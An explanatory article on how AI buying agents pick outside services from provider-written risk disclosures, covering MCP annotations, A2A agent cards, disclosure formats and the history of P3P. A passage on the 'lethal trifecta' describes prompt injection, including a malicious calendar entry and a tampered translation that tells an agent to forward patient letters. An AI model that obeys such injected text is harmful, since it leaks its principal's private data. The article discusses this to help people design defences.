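# AI agents that buy AI services on the strength of machine-readable risk disclosures

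## How an AI agent buys a service from another AI

An AI agent is a program in which a language model not only writes text but also takes actions, such as running code, querying a database or sending a message. Most agents lack some of what they need, so they call outside services (software tools, other AI models or other agents) for tasks such as translating a document or looking up a share price. An agent that chooses such a service on someone's behalf, and may pay for it, is a *buying agent*. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, and whoever offers the service is the *provider*.

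A buying agent chooses a service largely by reading the machine-readable descriptions that providers publish. Some of these descriptions are *risk disclosures*, which state what the service can do, what harm it may cause, and what safeguards it has. The agent's developer has to decide how much to let it rely on these disclosures, which is difficult because the providers who write them want to make the sale.

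The practice goes back to research systems from 2023. In one of them, HuggingGPT, ChatGPT split a request into subtasks and picked a model for each from the Hugging Face library based on the models' descriptions.

### The steps of a purchase

Suppose a clinic tells its agent to get 1,000 patient letters translated and to file the translations. The agent's language model first splits the job into parts. The clinic's software can fetch the letters and file the translations, but the translation needs an outside service.

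The agent then collects candidates. It may already have a provider's web address, or it may query a *registry*, a directory in which buying agents look up services. Either way, it gets a description of each candidate, and its software adds those descriptions to the model's *context*, the text the model processes to produce its next output. The model compares the descriptions with the task and names one service. The software sends that service the data the job needs (here, letters full of medical details), along with a payment if the service charges, and receives the translations.

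*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes much the same sequence for agents that hire other agents. It places the security boundary at the moment the descriptions enter the model's context. From then on, text that a stranger wrote can influence the model's decision before the stranger's service has done anything, even if no person has read the text.

*Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two designs. In a deterministic system, a developer fixes in advance which agents run and in what order, so the buying agent makes no choice. In a description-driven system, a model matches each request against the agents' published summaries. The deterministic design is predictable but fails on requests the developer did not foresee, so general-purpose assistants tend to use descriptions.

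### Two protocols and their registries

Most of the public activity uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects a model to tools. A program called a server offers one or more tools. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of them, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the input it expects. The model selects a tool, and the client sends the call. A server can add *tool annotations*, optional fields that describe how a tool behaves, such as whether it only reads data.

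The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. These rules should hold for some months, since Model Context Protocol has scheduled the next version for March 2027.

The second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent find another and delegate a task to it. Google released it in April 2025. The Linux Foundation now governs it, and the current version is 1.0.0, according to API Evangelist (2026). Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, count more than 150 supporting organisations. An agent describes itself in an *agent card*, a file that the provider places at a standard address on its own web domain. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list fourteen fields in the card.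 Eight are required, including a name, a free-text description and a list of skills, each with its own free-text description. No field is reserved for data retention or for the harm a service might do.

A card may also carry a *digital signature*, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a provider can correctly sign a card full of deceptive claims, so a valid signature doesn't show that the claims are true.

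A2A allows a buying agent to find the card in several ways. If the agent knows the provider's domain, it can fetch the card from the standard address, so according to A2A Project, it only needs to find the domain. Otherwise it can use a curated registry, or its developer can enter the address by hand. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft standard that would add a single file listing everything a domain offers, including MCP servers and A2A agents.

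Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the official MCP registry, an open catalogue, in preview in September 2025. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every version record in the registry and found descriptions, software packages and network addresses, but no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. When a model picks a tool, it therefore reads definitions that the provider's server supplies at that moment, and the registry keeps no copy to compare them with.

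Another important party is the *auditor*, an outsider who tests a service or examines its provider and reports the result. The A2A sequence runs from user to buying agent to provider and does not include an auditor, so anyone who wants one has to bring one in.

### The agent reads the description, not the service

The difficulties with agents that buy services arise because the model normally chooses a service without having seen it run, relying on text the provider wrote.

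People who buy from strangers rely on safeguards such as brands, reviews and the threat of a lawsuit. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anduin* that software agents cannot use these efficiently, and that anyone on an open network can list a service under any description they like. A malicious provider can do this by registering a domain and publishing a card that describes the service, without breaking into any system. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the A2A specification gives no binding guidance on whether to trust a card beyond checking that its format is correct.

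A disclosure can fail the buyer in three ways, and they have different causes.

**An honest disclosure misread.** Trombino and colleagues give a homely illustration. A company has an office management agent, whose description mentions desks, monitors, seating and meeting rooms, and a tech support agent, whose description mentions malfunctions and errors. An employee writes that her badge doesn't work. In many companies the people who run the building look after badges, but neither description mentions them, and "doesn't work" sounds technical, so the model will often send her to tech support. Nobody has lied. The descriptions were silent on the point that mattered, and the model guessed. (The example is a thought experiment, so it gives no idea how often this happens.)

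**A false or slanted disclosure.** The provider states something untrue or arranges true statements so that they mislead. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also consider an intruder who takes over a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its card with a malicious one. They rate this as the worse case because the intruder exploits trust that buyers had already granted.

An accurate disclosure can go out of date because the service changes, or because the provider revises the description while the buyer keeps using an old copy. Kraishan's census gives some idea of how common this is. Of 8,900 servers in the official registry with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses, and 40.6% had changed meaning or destination at least once while every identifier stayed the same. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change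 was zero days, so a review on the day of installation was typically out of date by that evening. The census also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

A changed description may well be a corrected one, so the 40.6% does not measure how many buyers were misled. A service can also change completely while its description stays the same, and registry data cannot show this. MCP partly addresses the problem, since a server that supports change notices should alert subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but that notice also comes from the provider.

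The remedy depends on the cause. A more careful reader would have sent the employee to the right desk, but careful reading doesn't help against a competent liar. An honest provider can still leave last spring's description online. If a provider knows its description is wrong and leaves it up anyway, the difference between stale and false can become unclear.

### How much of this happens today

Choosing a free tool and paying for a service are different acts, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

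Free tools are plentiful. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, identified 177,436 public MCP tools by February 2026, up from roughly 4,900 in January 2025. Over the same period, monthly downloads of the servers he could track rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Two thirds of the tools serve software development and other IT work. Downloads measure installation rather than use, and many will come from developers trying something out, so the figures are better evidence of wide interest than of wide reliance.

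Counts of servers vary by source. Kraishan found 21,643 in the official registry in August 2026. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers 17 marketplaces, including one run by Tencent with 1,088 listings and one run by Baidu with 45,340. The evidence is patchier for agents than for tools. Dey and Viradecha report more than 36,000 agents registered on Fetch.ai's Agentverse platform in early 2026, but a search of 36.1 million domains found only 310 public agent cards.

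Many of the servers listed in the directories do not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports attempts to connect to 400 randomly chosen, locally run servers. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange, and 37.5% never started. Remote servers did no better. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), 76 of 179 listed addresses accepted a connection. A buying agent can at least detect these stale listings itself by trying to connect.

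The word "free" is also slightly misleading. An MCP server's code runs with the user's credentials and file access, as Kraishan notes, so a bad choice can do serious harm even if the server charges nothing. When the agent pays, the seller has revenue at stake, the model has a price to weigh against the seller's claims, and the buyer may not get the money back.

The number of MCP servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, by Stein's count. Several payment standards now compete. Hodge (2026) describes four in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analytics firm TRM Labs. Google's AP2 checks that a user authorised the agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user buy from a merchant inside a conversation with an assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines. The fourth, x402, builds payment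 into an ordinary web request. The agent asks for a resource, the server replies with a price, the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary called a facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain. As Hodge describes them, none of the four is meant to check that the seller's description is true.

Most of the reliable figures concern x402, because Hodge could see its full volume on public blockchains. Ramji and colleagues collected data on 66 million x402 payments between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

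Probably few x402 payments were purchases in any normal sense. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 settlements, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They examined which wallets had funded which to see whether money reached anyone outside the payer's own group. In 21% of settlements, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, which might be fakery or a payment company's internal bookkeeping. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, although up to $20.3 million could be genuine. The 25,163 listings of paid services led to 811 recipients, only 249 of which had ever earned ten dollars.

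Hodge examined the question from the buyer's side. After he removed self-payments and other suspicious flows, $25.6 million of x402 commerce remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of it looked like the work of AI agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Both the strict test behind the lower figure and the permissive test behind the upper one exclude any payer that repeats a fixed price. An agent that repeatedly pays one service the same amount would therefore not count, so the true share may be above 7.5%. Still, agents currently buy very little from strangers, so evidence on how they choose services has to come mainly from free tools and experiments.

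### Three offers for one job

The clinic's translation job would be a very large purchase by these standards. Suppose the buying agent finds three services that can do it. The services and all the figures are invented.

| Service | Price for 1,000 letters | Data-retention field | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | "Keeps no data" | None |
| B | $50 | "Keeps no data" | Signed card and outside audit |
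| C | $30 | Blank | None |

All three kinds of failure are possible here. The agent could take C's blank field to mean that C keeps nothing, when C's provider may never have filled it in. A's provider could be lying, and the agent couldn't tell from the wording of the claim. B's audit could accurately describe a storage system that B replaced last month. B's signature proves only that the card came from B, so any support for the claim itself comes from the audit. B costs the clinic $30 more than A, and whether the audit is worth that depends on how likely A's claim is to be false and how much a leak of 1,000 patient letters would cost.

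## Deciding what a risk disclosure must say

Before the clinic's agent can compare services A, B and C, its developer has to decide what information to require from their providers. The statement "keeps no data" doesn't specify whether logs and backups count as data, whether the company that hosts the provider's model keeps a copy, or when anyone last checked. The developer also has to decide what the agent should assume about C, whose provider left the field blank.

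Existing formats differ greatly in how much a provider is expected to disclose. The smallest, MCP's tool annotations, has four yes-or-no fields and a display title.

### The four MCP tool annotations

The Model Context Protocol schema defines the four fields and gives each a default value, which a client should assume when the server omits the field.

| Annotation | What "true" means | If blank, assume |
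|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, and not only add to them | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same input has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

(destructiveHint and idempotentHint only matter if the tool is not read-only.)

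All four defaults are pessimistic. A client should assume that a tool with no annotations changes things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to call twice, and reaches the outside world. Defaults can also be optimistic. The same schema treats a tool result with no error flag as a success, and an older privacy standard treated silence as a favourable statement.

The cautious defaults are weaker in practice than they look. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog, reported that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients most often use annotations to decide whether to ask the user before a call. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but show a list of files before a destructive tool deletes them.

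The clinic would learn little from these fields. All three translation services could truthfully give the same answers, because none of the four fields covers what happens to a letter after the provider receives it. A provider that stored every letter forever could still call its tool read-only, at least with respect to the clinic's own files.

### What an untrusted flag is worth

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) schema, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The maintainers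 compromised. They called every field a hint and told clients to distrust hints by default, but allowed a client to rely on them more or less, depending on how familiar the server is.

Hungerford and colleagues defend this outcome. They argue that a company running its own servers behind a login can let annotations drive its rules, while someone who installs a stranger's server should treat its annotations as informational at best. They also think imperfect annotations can feed a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules such as "no destructive tool without approval", provided the engine compares them with other signals. But they concede that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway, and they say most clients currently trust every installed server equally.

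Hosmer's argument seems stronger for these four hints when a stranger runs the server. A client that ignores a stranger's annotations falls back on the defaults, which are already set to the worst case. The client therefore does nothing differently if the stranger admits that a tool is destructive, and it has no reason to trust a claim that the tool is harmless. The policy engine can still work, but it has to rely mostly on the other signals.

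When a disclosure field asks for more than yes or no, an unfavorable answer can save the buying agent effort. If C's provider states that it deletes data after 90 days, and the clinic needs deletion within a day, the agent can reject C without checking the answer, because providers rarely make up facts that lose them sales.

The March post also offers a test for proposed annotations that a buyer can use. A *hint* informs a decision and should still be useful if some servers get it wrong, while a *contract* is something that software enforces. Hungerford and colleagues say that a field that is valuable only when it is true should be a contract, and belongs in the authorisation system, the network connection or the software that runs the tool. A title is acceptable as a hint because the worst outcome is a bad label on a screen, but a readOnlyHint from an unknown server is not, because the client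 would use it to skip a safety check.

A clinic that sends 1,000 letters to an AI provider can't rely on the provider's claim that it "keeps no data" alone, because it can't get the letters back if the claim turns out to be false. The clinic could block network access for a tool on its own computer, but it can't do that on a provider's servers. It therefore also needs evidence or a legal promise. Removing names and addresses before sending the letters would reduce the harm if the claim were false.

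### Risks that no single provider can disclose

Some risks arise only when an agent combines tools. The March post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can communicate externally. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email, so an attacker who controls one piece of text may be able to make the agent read private data and send it out. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. Hungerford and colleagues point out that the danger of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do in the same session.

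The clinic's agent already has two of the three capabilities, since it holds patient letters and reads translations from an outside service. If it can also send email, a translation that has been tampered with could instruct it to forward the letters to someone. The translation provider can't disclose this risk, because it doesn't know what other tools the agent has. But it can state whether its own service sees private data, whether the service's output may contain other people's text, and whether the service can send data elsewhere. The clinic's software then has to combine this with information about the agent's other tools. For example, it could require a person's approval for every outgoing message once the agent has read text from outside.

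The openWorldHint annotation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers part of this. Developers have proposed more annotations, and the April 2026 charter of an MCP interest group lists several drafts, including one on trust and sensitivity from staff at GitHub and OpenAI. The charter leaves open whether MCP needs a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary. The July 2026 version of the specification still has only the original four hints.

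### Formats that record more

Some buyers of ordinary software ask for a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the components inside a product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 can record a model's limitations, its assessed safety risk, whether it uses sensitive personal information, and whether it can act without human involvement. For the last two, the answers can be "yes", "no" or "no assertion", so a provider can decline to answer without seeming to say no. CycloneDX can include a *model card*, a short document about a model's uses, performance and limits. Both formats mainly describe what a model or software package is made of, and record much less about what a hosted service does with its customers' data.

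In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) argue that component inventories omit the most important information about an agent, which is what it may do. An inventory might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not that the agent can send an email without approval. Their format records the agent's autonomy, tools, permissions, memory and credentials, the steps that need a person's approval, and the logs the agent keeps. Whoever fills in the disclosure can also mark a field as unknown, not applicable, or inherited from another document.

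Researchers tested the AgentRiskBOM format on 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, using 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. For each category, they checked whether each format had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM covered 100% of the applicable categories, compared with 10.5% for views resembling a software bill of materials and 20.9% for views resembling an AI bill of materials.

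The 100% score is weak evidence, since Dutta and Moharir chose both the fields and the categories. For example, they count "memory leakage" as visible if a format records memory, data classification, retention and logging, all of which theirs records. They ran no attacks, and they say the scenarios measure only coverage. The older formats' low scores depend on the same choices and look a little harsh. For instance, they give AI bills of materials a zero for autonomy, though SPDX 3.0 has a basic field for it.

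Two of their other results are more useful to a buyer. In one test they made 33 changes to the agents' files, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their software identified every one. That is expected when a program compares two structured files, and the software can't detect a change that nobody declares. Still, a buying agent could use the same method to tell whether a provider has changed its retention period or only its marketing text.

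Dutta and Moharir also scored the agents' overall risk with two different formulas. The rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. A buyer should therefore ask for the underlying fields and not rely on a provider's summary rating.

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier format, designed around the European Union's AI Act. An AI Card has nine sections, including data processing, human involvement and a risk profile, and comes in one version for people and another for software. One purpose is to help people compare systems before buying. Each card covers one intended use of a system, which suits the clinic because a service that translates hotel reviews well may be dangerous with medication instructions. In a survey of 23 students of data protection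 and law, respondents suggested adding the retention period for personal data, the system's limitations and the dates of tests. The group was small and not made up of buyers, but A's claim lacks all three details.

### Claims that a test can prove false

The most demanding format is a working draft from September 2026. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want each profile to make a claim specific enough to fail a test. A profile covers one deployment, D, meaning a particular agent with a particular model version, set of tools, credentials and operating environment. Its scope is

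S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Here T is the level of autonomy, from T0 (the system only reads or suggests) to T4 (it acts within fixed limits without approval at the time). O is the setting the agent is meant for, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The full profile adds four elements to this scope:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E stands for the evidence and F for a set of pass-or-fail safety conditions. V covers how long the claim holds and what would void it. I identifies the issuer, the subject and the method, with signatures.

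Each part of the scope can be tested. If a profile lists moving money under A⁻, the claim is false when the agent's credentials would let it make a payment, even if it has never made one. If a profile claims level T2, at which a person approves every material action, but the logs show people approving everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3.

Hsu and colleagues also require every important field to show where its value came from. The source may be a measurement, a reading from the system's configuration, an extract from a signed document or a statement from a named owner. If a field has no source, the author marks it "absent". The profile as a whole has one of three assurance levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests its own agent, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor tests it.

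By this standard, A's "keeps no data" is at best the owner's assertion, and it falls short of Level 1 if no named person vouches for it. B's audit might support a Level 3 claim, but replacing the storage system after the audit could invalidate that claim.

The draft is for financial institutions that document the agents they run, and it treats a vendor's documents only as evidence. It lists 55 controls, far more than anyone could expect a small translation company to document for a $30 job. The clinic can still copy its labels for sources, its expiry date and its list of changes that void a claim.

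### What providers disclose today

Few providers publish anything close to this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. It has eight safety fields for each agent, or 240 entries in total, and found no public information for 135 of them. It found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model.

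Disclosure varied widely. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had it in only one. Business products had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. This makes it harder for a clinic to choose a business product, although these products listed security certifications more often.

Staufer and colleagues use three labels for blank entries. "None" means they confirmed something was absent, "Not applicable" means the question didn't fit the agent, and "None found" means they found no public information. So the 23 agents without information on third-party testing may include some that outsiders tested privately. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

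Experience with model cards suggests that more documentation wouldn't necessarily help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer had tested, how the model had failed, or under what conditions. A buying agent can make almost no use of such warnings because they apply equally to every model.

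The cards also rarely included whether a developer had trained a model on another model's output, so downstream users couldn't tell where the model's safety behaviour came from. A model's number of downloads had essentially no relationship to how much governance information its card contained (R² below 0.01). The measure of governance information counts keywords, so it reflects how much a card mentions safety but not how well it covers the subject.

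Chae and colleagues studied models that anyone can download, and their proposed template excludes closed, hosted services. Their findings therefore apply to the clinic only indirectly, for instance if a translation company runs one of these models behind its service.

Buyers could change what providers publish. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that standard risk measures let buyers, insurers and investors compare companies, which rewards those that reduce risk and pushes competitors to follow. The measures they suggest mostly describe how a company builds large models, including how much it spends on safety work, so they wouldn't be enough to choose between three translation services. Tomei and colleagues also warn about costs, citing research in which a tripling of compliance costs could turn a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss.

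If the clinic's agent rejected every service with a missing field, it might have no services left, and any that remained would tend to come from large companies that can afford the paperwork. It is better to ask for a few fields that are relevant to the job and require only some of them.

### A field list for the translation job

For the clinic, eight fields are probably enough.

| Field | Unit | Scope | Date | Evidence link | If blank, assume |
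|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Days after delivery | Letters, translations, logs and backups, including subcontractors' copies | Last confirmed | Audit report or deletion records | Kept indefinitely |
| Use for training | Yes or no | Letters, translations and anything derived from them | Terms took effect | Contract terms | Yes |
| Recipients | Company names and countries | Everyone who handles the text, including the model's host | Latest list | Subcontractor list | Unknown companies receive it |
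| Serious translation errors | Errors per 1,000 letters | Medical letters, this language pair, this version | Test | Test report, with method | Untested |
| Actions | List | Everything the service can do besides return text | Latest configuration | Permission settings or test log | It can write, delete and send |
| Outside text in output | Yes or no | Text from web pages, other customers or other agents | Latest configuration | Design document or test log | Yes |
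| Breach notice | Hours after discovery | Any exposure of the clinic's letters | Terms took effect | Contract clause | No notice |
| Version and expiry | Version number and expiry date | All the claims above | Issue | Signed card | All claims have expired |

A blank never means "none" or "zero". A provider that keeps no data should enter "0 days", one that doesn't know should enter "unknown", and one to which the question doesn't apply should enter "not applicable" and say why. The agent treats "unknown" like a blank when it assesses the risk, but it has no reason to ask the provider again.

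The clinic should insist that the disclosure state retention, use for training, recipients, and version and expiry, since it can't undo a mistake about where patient letters have gone. If one of these is blank, the agent asks the provider once and drops the service if it gets no usable answer. The agent can work around blanks elsewhere in the disclosure. If nobody has tested the translations, a bilingual member of staff can check a sample. If the output might contain outside text, the agent can treat it as untrusted, which is wise in any case.

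On this list, C's blank means the agent should assume the letters stay on C's servers indefinitely, until C's provider says otherwise. A's "keeps no data" is incomplete because it has no scope, date or evidence. A's provider might respond with "0 days, covering letters, translations, logs and backups at this company and its one subcontractor, confirmed on 1 December 2026". That could still be a lie, but it would be much harder to excuse later as a misunderstanding. For B, the agent should check the date of the audit and whether it covered the version now running.

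Each item on the list also needs a field to hold it, and neither A2A's agent card nor MCP's annotations have one reserved for retention. MCP does let a provider attach custom fields to a tool under _meta, which Hungerford and colleagues recommend as a way to try out an idea before proposing it as a standard. Off-the-shelf clients won't read a field they weren't programmed to recognize. The clinic can program its own agent to read one, but it would have to tell A, B and C what to fill in, so for now it may be easier to send them the list as a questionnaire.

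## What happened when earlier software relied on self-declared labels

Even if A, B and C all fill in the clinic's questionnaire, the clinic still has to decide how much its agent should trust the answers. AI services have not described their own risks for long enough to leave much of a record, but software has acted on self-declared labels since the 1990s. Browsers, search engines, app stores and investors' programs have all used them, and researchers have checked many of the labels against the facts.

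The browsers' case is closest to the clinic's. They read coded statements about privacy and acted on them without asking anyone.

### P3P and the cookie rule

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2002, let websites state their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. In practice it mattered mainly for *cookies*, small files that a site stores in the browser and gets back on later visits. A first-party cookie belongs to the site the user is visiting, while a third-party cookie belongs to another party with content on the page, often an advertiser, who can use it to track the user across sites.

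A site could describe its practices in a detailed file, the full policy, and in a *compact policy*, a string of three- and four-character codes that it sent with a cookie. PHY meant that the site collected names, addresses or phone numbers, TEL meant telemarketing, and IND meant that it might keep the data indefinitely. Compact policies were optional, but a site that used one also had to publish a full policy, according to *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), the main study of these codes.

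Internet Explorer was the only browser to make much use of P3P. According to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document*, the browser downloaded a full policy only when a user asked to see it. It therefore decided what to do with a cookie from the codes alone. At the default setting, versions 6 to 8 worked roughly like this:

1. If a third-party cookie came without a compact policy, the browser rejected it.
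2. If there was a compact policy, the browser looked for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. These described the use of personally identifiable information without a chance to opt in or out.
3. If the browser found such a combination, it rejected a third-party cookie. It kept a first-party cookie only until the end of the session.
4. If it found none, it accepted the cookie.

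Step 4 caused the problem. Microsoft's *Privacy Templates* (2010) confirms that the browser accepted any policy that matched none of the rules, so it was only checking for admissions. A site that used people's phone numbers for telemarketing without giving them a choice would lose its third-party cookie if it disclosed this by sending the codes PHY and TEL, but would keep the cookie if it left both out.

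P3P's design supported this reading of a missing code. Each code stated that a site did something, so leaving a code out meant that the site did not do it. As Leon and colleagues point out, a policy with no code for any category of data effectively stated that the site collected no data. As a safeguard, P3P required a site to send at least one code for each of five subjects (purpose, recipients, retention, categories of data, and users' access to their data) unless it declared that it collected nothing identifiable. But Internet Explorer didn't check that these codes were there, and it ignored codes it didn't recognise.

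| What came with a third-party cookie | What Internet Explorer did by default |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejected the cookie |
| Codes admitting use of personal data without a choice | Rejected the cookie |
| Real codes, but none for the categories of data | Usually accepted it |
| One meaningless code, such as "AMZN" | Accepted it |

An honest admission could thus cost a site its cookie, and so could sending nothing, while nonsense cost it nothing. (MCP's cautious defaults avoid this particular mistake.)

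### Accident and evasion in 33,139 policies

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. They couldn't see what each site did with its data, so they looked for errors that a program can find in the codes themselves: invalid codes, missing required codes, and codes that contradict each other. They found at least one error at 11,176 sites, about 34%.

At its default setting, the filter would have allowed cookies from sites with around 98% of the faulty policies and 99% of all policies in the sample, so it barely distinguished faulty policies from the rest.

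Some very large companies had faulty policies. Amazon sent AMZN, a code that does not exist. Facebook's policy contained only the codes DSP and LAW, which cover how users can settle disputes but not what data the site collects. A year earlier, Facebook had sent only HONK, which does not exist either.

Many errors were probably accidents. Administrators swapped letters, writing OPT for OTP, or used a code that had appeared only in early drafts of the standard. Another 5,295 sites, which the researchers left out of their count, added a harmless extra letter to one code. Whether a site had also published the required full policy is a clue to its intentions. Among sites whose codes contradicted each other about decisions affecting individuals, 40% had published one, which suggests that they were trying to follow the standard and had misunderstood it. Only about 7% of sites with missing codes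 had done so.

Other policies looked like attempts to get past the filter. The same three codes, CAO PSA OUR, turned up 2,756 times. The string is invalid because it has no code for retention or categories of data. The researchers traced it to Microsoft's own support site, which offered it as a fix for a real problem. Internet Explorer treated a framed page as third-party content even when it came from the same server as the page around it, so ordinary sites were losing their own cookies. Only 31 of the policies with this string came with a full policy.

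A second string, from a blog post on the O'Reilly site, appeared 4,360 times. The post's author promised that the string would let a cookie survive any privacy setting. It contained none of the errors the researchers tested for, so the sites that used it are not among the 11,176. The researchers examined 30 of these sites by hand. They couldn't find a human-readable privacy policy at 15, and at the other 15 the policy did not properly match the codes. The 34% figure is therefore a minimum, because a check for formal errors can't catch policies like these.

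Leon and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted their cookies accepted and did not consider whether the codes were accurate, which is a little different from lying. Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum told Carson, in *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, that webmasters typically saw a blocked cookie as a technical fault. They swapped one code for another without realising that they had written a new privacy policy for their company. The Microsoft support page makes this easy to believe. A buying agent will probably encounter providers who likewise paste in whatever values make their listing work.

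The format also made it hard for companies to be honest. Lorrie Cranor, who helped design P3P and worked on the 2010 study, gave Carson the example of a company that collects both personal and anonymous data but builds profiles only from the anonymous data. The company could not express this in P3P's codes, and the closest truthful answer would have made it look worse than it was.

Certification did not help much either. TRUSTe was a company that awarded privacy seals to websites. Of the sites it certified, 391 had compact policies, and 134 of those policies (34%) contained errors, the same share as in the whole sample. Leon and colleagues infer that TRUSTe wasn't reviewing the codes when it issued seals. For the clinic, B's audit therefore supports only the claims that the auditor examined.

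### Microsoft's repair

In February 2012 Microsoft accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's privacy settings (Engadget, *Microsoft finds Google bypassed Internet Explorer's privacy settings too*, 2012). Google's compact policy began with the words "This is not a P3P policy!" and gave the address of a page with more information. A person would have understood this, but the browser ignored the words as undefined codes and accepted the cookie. In a statement that Barnes (2012) forwarded to a W3C mailing list, Google's Rachel Whetstone replied that it was impractical to comply with P3P while offering modern web features, and that Microsoft knew this.

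Internet Explorer 10 and 11 offered a partial fix. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation*, a post from October 2013, describes an option that rejects any compact policy containing an undefined code. It would block Google's sentence and Amazon's AMZN, but not policies that use only real codes and leave others out, such as CAO PSA OUR and the O'Reilly string. Of the 11,176 faulty policies from 2010, only 3,839 contained an invalid code.

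Even this probably helped few people. ITPro Today's *Should I turn on Internet Explorer's 'Enable Strict P3P Validation' option?* notes that the option was off by default, and most users never change their default privacy settings. Leon and colleagues had predicted that sites would correct faulty policies if the browser rejected them, though errors that are harder to detect might then become more common. Polonetsky also thought sites would take more care with their policies if mistakes got their cookies blocked. Strict checking stayed optional, so these predictions were never tested.

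Sites faced few other consequences. World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a history of privacy self-regulation, found that neither P3P nor any trade association had a way to enforce it, and lawyers disagreed about whether a code bound the site at all. The other browsers never acted on the codes in the same way, and W3C records that the group working on the next version stopped because too few implementers supported it. The 2013 post recommended an alternative, Tracking Protection Lists, which browsers use to block content from listed addresses regardless of what the owners say about their privacy practices.

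### The keywords tag

Search engines stopped relying on a self-declared label much sooner. The label was the *keywords tag*, a line in a web page's code where the owner can list the page's subjects. Visitors don't normally see it. In the 1990s search engines judged pages only by their own content, so a site could attract more visitors by listing popular words that had nothing to do with the page.

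Google (2009) said it had stopped using the keywords meta tag for ranking many years earlier because people abused it so often. By then search engines also relied on evidence from outside the page, such as links from other sites. Search Engine Journal reports that Yahoo had dropped the tag by 2009 and that Bing called it dead for ranking in 2014. Nobody repaired the tag, although search engines could have checked each list of keywords against its page. A search engine that has processed the page no longer needs the list.

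A page's owner doesn't fully control which other pages link to it. Using links as evidence therefore made cheating harder, but didn't end it, because people soon learned to buy and trade them.

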